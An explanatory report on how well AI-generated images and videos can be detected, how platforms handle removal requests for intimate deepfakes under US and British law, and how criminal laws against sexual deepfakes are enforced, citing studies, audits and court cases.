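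To build a detector, developers train a neural network on large sets of photographs and AI-generated images. The network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights so that photographs score closer to 0 and generated images closer to 1. Developers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, and the software labels any image that scores above it as fake.

The network can use any difference between the photographs and the generated images. Some differences come from how generators work. Many, for example, build a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it, which leaves patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera would not produce. Other differences are accidental. If all the photographs were JPEG files and none of the generated images were, the network could score perfectly just by recognising JPEG compression. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, removed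 this shortcut by compressing all their images in the same format. They also paired the generated images with photographs of similar subjects.

Their own detector first passes each image through filters that bring out faint traces. One subtracts from each pixel the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, which leaves only fine texture. Another shrinks the image to half its size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the detail that resizing destroys. Other filters compare the red, green and blue channels, and a separate part of the network measures the strength of coarse and fine patterns across the whole image. Removing any one group of filters lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, so the detector seems to depend on combining several weak traces.

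### Why new generators defeat old detectors

Different generators leave different traces in their images, and a detector learns the traces in its training data. *Fleet* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on images from 11 generators. Detectors can now identify images from older generators well. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.9 per cent on a benchmark that includes ProGAN, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

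Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most of the detectors were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, since half the test images were photographs. Three labelled almost every image real, so they caught at most 0.2 per cent of the fakes.

One of the three, AIDE, rose from 50 to 87 per cent accuracy after the researchers retrained it on 12,660 images from their new collection. Its design could cope with the new generators, but its original training data was out of date. On DailyBench, another collection from 2026, the retrained AIDE fell to 52 per cent, and this time it labelled 79 per cent of the photographs as fake. Ding and colleagues' own detector scored 88.5 per cent on their collection and 69.8 per cent on DailyBench.

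The threshold can be part of the problem. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that image detectors applied to video may still pick up traces of forgery, but a threshold chosen for images no longer separates real from fake. Many studies therefore report AUC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100.

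Detectors don't always fail on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called FOX averaged an AUC of 93.4 per cent on 14 generators released after December 2024. Four rival designs trained on the same images scored between 82.5 and 88.8, so the training data probably explains much of the result. But FOX's developers ran this test themselves, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a threshold fixed in advance would work on the next generator.

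### From laboratory samples to circulating fakes

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses material that people had found suspicious online in 2024, whereas laboratory tests often use files straight from a generator. The 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from X's Community Notes and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. Seven analysts labelled the items, mostly by tracing them to their sources, and discarded those they could not classify. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed about whether something was real or fake in 2.1 per cent of videos and none of the images.

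Nine open-source detectors had AUCs between 87 and 100 per cent on the tests in their original publications, but between 43 and 63 per cent on the new material. The paper reports average falls of 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images, though its published video scores give a fall of about 41 per cent. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than chance, so a detector that falls from 100 to 50 per cent has lost all its ability to distinguish real from fake.

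As of December 2024, the best commercial detectors were 78 per cent accurate on video and 82 per cent on images. 99 per cent of the images flagged by the image detector were fake, but it missed 29 per cent of the fakes. The sample was harder to classify than everyday material because people submitted items they could not judge themselves. Both the fakes and the detectors are now two years old.

Newer tests show a similar gap. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly in connection with news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten purpose-built image detectors flagged 28 per cent of the fakes and 12 per cent of the genuine photographs. The detector that did best on eight earlier benchmarks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on photographs)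 of 95 per cent on those benchmarks, but only 61 per cent on this collection.

General-purpose AI models that accept pictures did better. They flagged an average of 52 per cent of the fakes and 6 per cent of the photographs, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, flagged 60 per cent and 1.6 per cent. These models can also use general knowledge and the context around a picture. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the real sign had survived the wildfire. On 126 fakes embedded in posts, the models' average detection rate fell by 13 percentage points when the researchers cropped out captions and other surrounding material. All the fakes in the collection had already been documented, and some may have been in the models' training data, so the models could do worse on new fakes.

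Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most of the 24 systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the systems distinguished the edited version from the original.

Video detectors are weaker still. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven conventional detectors on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and on 16,056 fakes. Nine generators made the fakes from the first frame of each real clip and a description of what followed. The detectors' average AUC was between 44 and 57 per cent, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of the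 real clips, they caught between 3 and 8 per cent of the fakes, about as many as flagging clips at random would catch.

AI videos are harder to detect after they have been shared. Liang and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to detect AI video, which caught 46 per cent of the fakes at first but only 1.4 per cent after the clips went through a simulation of sharing on social media. Some detectors also depend on generators' watermarks. *RobustSora* (2025) found that the share of AI videos caught by ten models fell by 5 to 8 percentage points when researchers removed the watermarks.

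### How well people do

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers on high-quality fakes, with 86,155 participants in total. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.9 to 62.1, so the result is consistent with guessing. People scored 53.2 per cent on images and 57.3 per cent on video. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent, which was reliably above chance but of little practical use.

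The studies behind these averages differ widely in their results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an online experiment, run from August 2025 to January 2026, in which 1,664 people viewed 20 portraits each and classified 85.2 per cent correctly on average. Two-thirds of the portraits came from ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3, so anyone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67 per cent. But participants did almost equally well on real photographs (85.7 per cent) and AI portraits (84.7 per cent), according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalysed the data. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, a difference of about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

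The result was very different in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), where 165 participants were right 54 per cent of the time on a deliberately difficult set of images that included carefully chosen Midjourney output. A determined forger can also make many versions and post the best one, so this test may be closer to what people face from such a forger.

Liang and colleagues had five reviewers judge each video clip. The reviewers identified 68.6 per cent of the fakes from open generators but 52.9 per cent of those from closed ones. For ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a closed generator, the figure was 40.7 per cent. The most convincing crisis videos therefore came from companies that can still refuse requests, and some of these companies' filters rejected part of what the researchers submitted.

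Training seems to help modestly. Diel and colleagues pooled experiments on ways to improve detection and found accuracy of 65.1 per cent, about ten points above the overall average. These experiments included help from AI and exaggeration of a fake's distortions as well as training with feedback. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2 per cent in similar experiments on faces, a gain of six points. Neither figure isolates training, and both compare different experiments, not the same people before and after. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found mixed results when they reviewed attempts to improve detection in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*. Kim and Kim conclude from earlier research that lists of telltale signs may do little, while practice with feedback can work better. Even then, people may have to learn new signs when the generators change.

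### What a flag is worth

How much to trust a detector's flag depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common fakes are among the items it checks.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images, and one in 1,000 is fake. Its detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images. It will flag 95 of the 100 fakes, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine images. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged images, or 1.9 per cent, are fake.

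The calculation is easier with odds. This detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine image (0.95/0.05 = 19), so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 19. On the platform, the odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999. In a bank's fraud queue where one item in five is fake, they rise from 1:4 to 19:4, so 83 per cent of flagged items are fake. On a newsroom's list of suspect clips, half of them fake, they rise from 1:1 to 19:1, so 95 per cent of flagged clips are fake.

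The table repeats the calculation with Yu and colleagues' results for images. The shares of fakes in the three settings are illustrative, and a real detector's error rates would vary from one setting to another.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right if 1 in 1,000 is fake | If 1 in 5 is fake | If 1 in 2 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 83% | 95% |
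| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Average purpose-built image detector | 28% | 12% | 0.2% | 37% | 70% |

Gemini's flags are the most trustworthy because it rarely flags a genuine photograph. But it misses 40 per cent of the fakes, so if half of the newsroom's items were fake, about 29 per cent of those it passed would be fake. An editor could take a flag seriously but should not assume that an unflagged item is genuine.

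The hypothetical detector would have to flag fewer than one genuine image in 1,000 for half of the platform's flags to be right. The lowest rate among the 24 systems that Yu and colleagues tested was 14 in 1,000.

### Where detection helps

Detection software is useful for prioritising what people check. On the hypothetical platform, reviewers could find 95 of the 100 fakes by checking 5,090 images instead of 100,000. If the platform labelled or removed flagged images automatically, it would wrongly penalise 4,995 genuine ones.

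The reviewers would need to check other sources as well as examine the media itself. Chandra and colleagues' analysts searched for earlier copies of a picture, compared clips with full-length originals and consulted professional fact-checkers. This works even on a fake that looks perfect, but it takes time and depends on finding a source. Newsrooms often have time to do it for a few important clips, but platforms can't do it for every upload.

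In a forensic investigation, a detector's score can flag a suspicious file or part of one, but detectors err too often for a score to settle a case by itself. Forgers can also run a fake through public detectors and post only a version that passes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which simply lowering a file's quality defeated most open-source detectors.

Even a perfect detector would not prevent most of the harm from sexual deepfakes, because that harm does not depend on deceiving anyone. A detector might help Ruth if her employer believed the picture, but it could also hurt her. Detectors often miss partial edits, so if her former colleague altered only the clothing in a real photograph, the result might be rated "probably real", and her employer might take that as proof. She would do better to show her employer the staff photograph the colleague used to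 make the fake.

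## Removal of intimate deepfakes by platforms

The woman in a sexual deepfake usually wants it deleted, even if it has been detected or labelled as fake. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to delete an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. British law requires them to act swiftly but sets no such deadline. In practice, both laws depend heavily on the victim finding the image and the platform being willing to comply.

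### Discovery and the first report

Ruth learns about the deepfake from someone in the group chat. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes other victims who heard from friends or strangers, or found the picture in a casual search. She could run a reverse image search for more copies, but she would have to give her photograph to another company, as Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) points out.

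Ruth then has to contact every site that hosts a copy, and some have no contact form. Until 2026, her strongest tool in the United States would have been copyright law, which makes platforms promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman could use this route if she had photographed herself, but Ruth probably could not, because someone else took her staff picture. X passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture.

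Qiwei and colleagues measured how much the legal duty affected removal. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, used facial recognition to check that they resembled nobody real, and posted each picture ten times on X, using ten new accounts in total. They then reported 25 of the posts as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed the pictures from all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts. It removed none of the others in the three weeks the researchers watched.

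The pictures averaged only eight views each, and X might have responded faster to a nudity report about a picture that was spreading. But low viewership can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the copyright group had just as few viewers. The audit is good evidence that in 2024 X processed the reports that federal law required it to and neglected the others.

### The duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

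Congress created a similar duty for intimate images, real or synthetic, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act also made publishing such images a crime, effective immediately, but gave platforms a year to prepare.

The duty covers public websites, apps and online services that mainly provide a forum for user material, including messages, images, videos and games. It also covers any site that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Internet access providers and email are exempt. So are most sites that choose what they publish and only let readers comment on it, such as newspaper sites. Non-profit organisations have the same duty as companies.

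A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature of the person depicted, or of someone authorised to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual
- contact details

Ruth does not need to own the copyright, and the Act does not require her to send proof of identity, which X's nudity form required in 2024. She does not need an account with the platform either, according to advice from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attorney summarised in National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026).

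The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. In that time, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". This could save victims from having to report each copy. When Qiwei and colleagues reported one copy of a picture in a preliminary test, X left the duplicates up, even those posted by the same account.

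The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. If it counted each ignored request as a violation, a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe about $5.3 million. Meta could easily pay that, but it would ruin a small forum. Ruth would receive none of the money. The Act creates no private right of action, so she could not sue the platform under it (Wilson Sonsini, *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk*, 2025).

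### Whether 48 hours is fast enough

Most people who see a post see it early. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours, so a platform that took the full 48 hours allowed for removal could delete a picture after most of the damage was done. The 48 hours also start only when the platform receives the request. If the person depicted hears about the picture on the third day and reports it that evening, it could lawfully stay up until the fifth.

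A newer study, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), supports this concern. It took a year of removal records from five large platforms in the European Union and fed the delays into a simulation of how illegal content spreads. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people exposed, but removal after the longer delays the platforms had reported did not. The study covered illegal content in general and estimated exposure rather than measuring it. A sexual deepfake in a small group chat may spread quite differently. Late removal still helps Ruth, because a future employer who searches her name next year won't find the picture.

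### Reappearance and StopNCII

Ruth's former colleague still has the file and can upload it again. The Act has no explicit rule on copies posted after the platform has dealt with a request, and a cropped or recoloured version is arguably not "identical". The FTC asks platforms only to consider using hashes to block removed pictures from being uploaded again. If a platform doesn't use them, Ruth may have to send a new request for every upload.

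StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, tries to stop intimate pictures from being shared online without consent. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates a perceptual hash. Only the hash leaves her device, so no moderator at StopNCII has to look at the picture. StopNCII passes the hash to participating platforms, which can compare it with pictures that users upload. A single submission can reach several companies.

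By November 2025, victims had used StopNCII.org to protect 2 million images in more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had risen by 97 per cent in a year. These figures count the images that people submitted, so they measure demand for the service and not how many uploads platforms blocked. Bluesky was among the latest platforms to join the service.

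StopNCII is better suited to real photographs than to deepfakes. If a woman's former partner threatens to publish a nude photograph she sent him, she often has her own copy and can submit its hash before he posts anything. Ruth can submit a hash only after she obtains the deepfake, and by then some people have seen it. Her former colleague can also generate another picture from the same staff photograph, and its hash will not match the first one's. Heavy edits to a picture can also prevent a match.

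### American enforcement up to December 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, Reddit, Discord, Snapchat and TikTok, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to submit them. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, Ferguson's letters went further than the statute by asking platforms to give each request a tracking number and to explain any refusal.

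The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, without naming them publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC told each company that staff had "reason to believe" it was a covered platform and had failed to comply. This is an odd use of a removal law, because a nudification site could add a request form, delete whatever pictures victims managed to find on it, and keep selling new ones.

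The FTC was still asking the public for complaints in its 23 September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December, it had apparently not announced any lawsuit or settlement under the removal duty, or published the number of complaints. Nobody seems to have repeated the X experiment since the duty began, either. There is therefore no good public evidence on whether the large platforms now remove nearly everything on time.

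The outlook is worse for sites that specialise in such material. In *It's Too Soon To Tell* (2026), Alejandro Cuevas of Princeton University reported that 4chan had added instructions for removal requests, but he and his colleagues had seen no substantial deletions. He thought few people had sent requests. Two other forums, each with millions of registered users, had no removal process and did not seem to be rushing to set one up. They were not yet breaking the law, because Cuevas was writing six days before the deadline.

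In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that had published sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure makes the whole site unavailable at that address without each woman on it having to file a request, though an operator who keeps the files can try to reopen elsewhere.

### Britain's duties and the 4chan fines

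Britain's Online Safety Act regulates a platform's overall system more than its response to each removal request. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) shows what happens when a site refuses to cooperate. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment and got no reply. It opened an investigation in June and fined the site £20,000 in October for ignoring two requests for information. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, made up of £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000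 for inadequate terms of service. It could also charge daily penalties of up to £800 until 1 June, or about £48,000 at most.

None of these fines was for leaving a sexual deepfake online. 4chan, which is based in the United States, ridiculed the regulator and had not paid its earlier fines, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. As a stronger measure, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising firms withdraw their services, or to make internet providers block the site in Britain. As of Ofcom's update on 21 April 2026, the investigation was still open and it had reported no such order.

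### Abusive notices and lawful pictures

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), the legal scholar Jess Miers accepts that intimate image abuse is a serious harm but calls the American law a "weapon of mass censorship". A platform that keeps a reported picture risks a fine if it turns out to be non-consensual, whereas the Act protects it from being sued if it deletes a lawful picture in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will delete. Someone who dislikes an adult performer could therefore get a picture she posted herself removed by falsely claiming to represent her. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such step.

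Defenders can reply that the protection applies only where the facts make unlawful publication apparent, so a platform that deletes everything without looking may lose it. Leaving up a deepfake of Ruth is also a worse mistake than deleting a lawful picture, because the platform can restore the picture later but can't make people forget the deepfake. This is a good reason to delete first, but the poster should still have a way to object afterwards, and Congress could add one without lengthening the 48 hours.

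Cuevas had seen no sign of people using false requests to suppress speech. This is only mildly reassuring, because he wrote before the deadline and mostly about forums that had received few requests or had no process for them. False requests are more likely to succeed on large platforms, which have more to lose from a fine and host more lawful speech that could be deleted.

### Private messages

The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC attorney's advice lists messaging services among those the Act may cover. If Ruth's group chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company that runs it cannot read the messages. A member could forward the picture to the company as evidence, but the company still could not search other chats for copies.

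The Act's wording gives an encrypted service some flexibility. The service must make "reasonable efforts" to find known copies, and the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". On that reading, the service could act against a reported account without inspecting everybody's messages. But until the FTC or a court confirms this, nervous companies might scan pictures on users' phones or abandon encryption, and many people who have nothing to do with deepfakes would lose privacy.

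### What victims still have to do

Even when a platform cooperates, the victim does most of the work of getting the images removed. She has to look at the pictures, record where they are and explain to strangers that she did not consent. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) studied how victims report intimate image abuse and concluded in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* that platforms' structures and practices make the harm worse. The Act lets Ruth authorise someone else to report for her, which could help if support organisations have enough staff.

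Some people exploit victims' desperation. In October 2026, the FTC obtained a court order halting Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to people threatened with the release of sexual images. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* reports that the company charged between $1,499 and $20,000 for services that the FTC alleges it often did not deliver. The FTC did not bring the case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

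A site can misuse the information victims send when they ask it to remove pictures. RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026), a tabloid account of an FBI affidavit, reports that one site required women to send photo identification with their requests, and that investigators later found it selling a collection that seemed to contain the removed pictures, along with copies of the women's documents. These are allegations, but they are a reason for Ruth to contact a hostile site through a lawyer or support organisation, if at all.

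### The NO FAKES bill

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not help Ruth with a deepfake that showed her stealing from her employer, because it covers only intimate images. The NO FAKES bill, introduced in its current form in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, whether sexual or not. Platforms could avoid liability by removing an unauthorised replica promptly after a notice. As introduced, the bill would also require many platforms to block later uploads that matched the removed replica's digital fingerprint, so Ruth would not have to report the same file repeatedly.

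The bill's wider scope makes mistakes more likely. Nude pictures posted without consent rarely have a legitimate purpose, but parody, news reports and documentaries often depict real people without asking them. The bill has exceptions for such uses, but a platform would have to judge from a brief takedown notice whether one applied.

By mid-June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a bill to create a reporting system for deepfakes, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The bill was apparently the NO FAKES Act. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns but said they believed these could be resolved before the full Senate voted. The bill does not appear to have become law.

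## Criminal laws against sexual deepfakes and their enforcement

Criminal laws target the people who make sexual deepfakes, since deleting one deepfake does not stop its maker from producing another. Since the start of 2024, the United States, England and Wales, South Korea and Australia have introduced or widened offences covering sexual deepfakes of adults. Prosecutors have used them against some prolific offenders, but there is little evidence so far that the laws have made the abuse less common.

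### When the crime begins

A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a former colleague and keeps it on his laptop could go to prison for up to seven years in South Korea and up to six months in England. Making it is not a crime under federal law in the United States or Australia.

The table gives the maximum prison terms for deepfakes of adults. Separate laws deal with sexual images of children.

| | In force since | Creating | Possessing | Sharing | Threatening to share |
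|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 19 May 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | 2 years | 18 months |
| England and Wales | 31 January 2024 (sharing, threats); 6 February 2026 (creating) | 6 months | Not covered by these offences | 6 months, or 2 years with certain motives | 2 years |
| South Korea | 25 June 2020; widened 16 October 2024 | 7 years | 3 years | 7 years, or more if for profit | At least 1 year |
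| Australia (federal) | 3 September 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made it | Civil penalty |

The countries also differ on what the offender must have intended. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult without her consent, if the publisher meant to cause harm or actually caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count, so Ruth's former colleague could not escape liability by calling the picture a joke. The offence excludes pictures that show a matter of public concern and those that a reasonable person could tell from an authentic picture, so it doesn't cover a crude fake, even one that humiliates her. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so a defence lawyer could argue that sending a picture to a small group chat doesn't count.

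For the basic offences in England and Wales, prosecutors must prove that Ruth did not consent and that her former colleague had no reasonable belief that she did, but they need not prove that he wanted to hurt her. If he shared the picture to alarm, distress or humiliate her, or for sexual gratification, the maximum sentence rises from six months to two years. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to ask somebody else to make such a picture. That would apply to people in England who post requests on 4chan but never use the software themselves.

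South Korea's original 2020 offence covered only people who made a deepfake in order to distribute it, so someone caught with deepfakes could say he had never meant to show them to anyone. Legislators removed that requirement in 2024 and made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes. Australia's federal offence covers sending sexual deepfakes when the sender knows that the person shown does not consent, or is reckless about whether they consent. Some Australian states also punish creation. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that 48 American states had some law against intimate image abuse by 2023, though not all of those laws covered deepfakes.

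### Arrests, convictions and seizures

South Korea has by far the most detailed police figures of the four. The National Police Agency recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Police caught 682 suspects in 2024, 548 of them (80 per cent) teenagers. In the year to October 2025 they recorded 1,553 cases, and teenagers made up about 62 per cent of the suspects. The suspect figures include people whom police identified but did not detain, although news reports in English usually call them all arrests. Some adult offenders have received long sentences. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced the main defendant in a case whose victims included Seoul National University graduates to ten years in prison, which an appeal court later reduced to nine.

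James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 7 April 2026, when he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*), he targeted at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent them real and AI-generated nude pictures of themselves, sent pornographic deepfakes of one woman to her co-workers, and threatened to circulate more unless the women's mothers sent him nude photographs. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

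A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The deepfake offence carries at most two years, so most of the sentence must be for his other crimes. The offence took effect only in the last weeks of his campaign. Prosecutors could have convicted him of cyberstalking without the new Act, so his case is poor evidence of how much the Act adds.

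A case from May 2026 tests the law better because it rests on the new offence alone. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges against two men who had allegedly posted deepfakes since the day the Act took effect. One is accused of publishing at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums showing about 50, including women who were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

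The Justice Department does not appear to have published a total number of cases under the Act. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) mentions three cases it calls successful prosecutions, based on a review by the legal newsletter Court Watch. In all three, the offender had targeted several women.

Prosecutors have also used the Act to seize domain names. On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced the first such seizures, of CFake.com and SOCFake.com (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Italian police had alerted U.S. authorities, who gathered evidence and shared it with France. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of being an administrator of CFake. French investigators had found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos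 of 14,000 people on the site, along with 200,000 user accounts, according to a CyberScoop report cited by TechSpot.

CFake's landing page described its pictures as digitally altered, so visitors had good reason to know they were fake. A federal judge still found probable cause to believe that the site was violating the Act. Probable cause is a low standard, and the judge issued the warrant before the operators had a chance to argue, but the decision suggests that a disclaimer won't necessarily exempt a realistic fake from the law.

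Figures for Australia and for England and Wales are harder to interpret because the main sharing offence in each covers both real and synthetic images, so conviction counts would not show how many cases involved deepfakes. The English creation offence covers only synthetic images, so its figures will eventually be more useful.

Australia's best-known case was civil. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had sued him under the Online Safety Act 2021. A civil case cannot end in a prison sentence, but the regulator did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

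### After the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes announced its closure a week later. The site blamed the closure on a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider's decision. Because the two events were too close together to separate their effects, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as a single intervention and examined whether sexual deepfake activity on three other sites fell afterward.

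One of the three sites was 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where the researchers labelled 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1 per cent were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. The researchers did not name the other two sites, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes. Website B is a pornographic image site where users tag their own uploads.

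Simply comparing posts before and after the vote would be misleading, because a site may have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. They took other kinds of pornography on the same site, which the events should not have affected, and looked for a weighted mixture whose activity had closely followed the deepfake section's before the vote. They then used that mixture to predict the deepfake section's activity afterwards.

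Suppose that before the vote, 60 per cent of one section's weekly posts plus 40 per cent of another's matched the number in the deepfake section. After the vote, the first section has 600 posts a week and the second has 1,000. The method predicts 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 760 deepfake posts a week. If users actually post 1,000, the estimated effect is 240 extra posts a week.

To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as though the events had affected that section instead. If the deepfake section departs from its prediction more than each of 26 others, it ranks first out of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. A low p-value means a gap this unusual would rarely arise by chance.

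| Section | Measure | Weekly difference from prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
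| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The differences are large on two of the sites. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so the extra 737 equaled about half the average. 4chan's request board averaged around 10,000, so the extra posts there equaled about a third.

It is uncertain whether the vote and the closure caused the increases, although the paper says that the Act's passage "caused" some of them. Activity on Website A began to depart from the predicted level in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to the British Online Safety Act, whose deadline for risk assessments fell on 16 March. When the researchers moved the starting date to that deadline, they estimated a gap of 763 posts a week, which is fairly strong evidence that activity increased, whatever the cause.

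On Website B, neither "Fakes" nor "Celebrities" changed significantly. Some of the growth in "AI-generated" may have come from users changing how they tagged their pictures. On 4chan, an outage lasted from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote. The researchers had only ten boards to rank there, including the request board itself, so the lowest p-value they could get was 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

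Better tools could also account for part of the growth. Alibaba released Wan, an open video model, in February 2025, and Cui and colleagues later found that most of the videos on a 4chan board were made with it. Better AI video would increase posts about deepfakes without affecting most of the other pornography in the comparison, so the method would wrongly attribute the increase to the vote and the closure.

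### Deterrence and displacement

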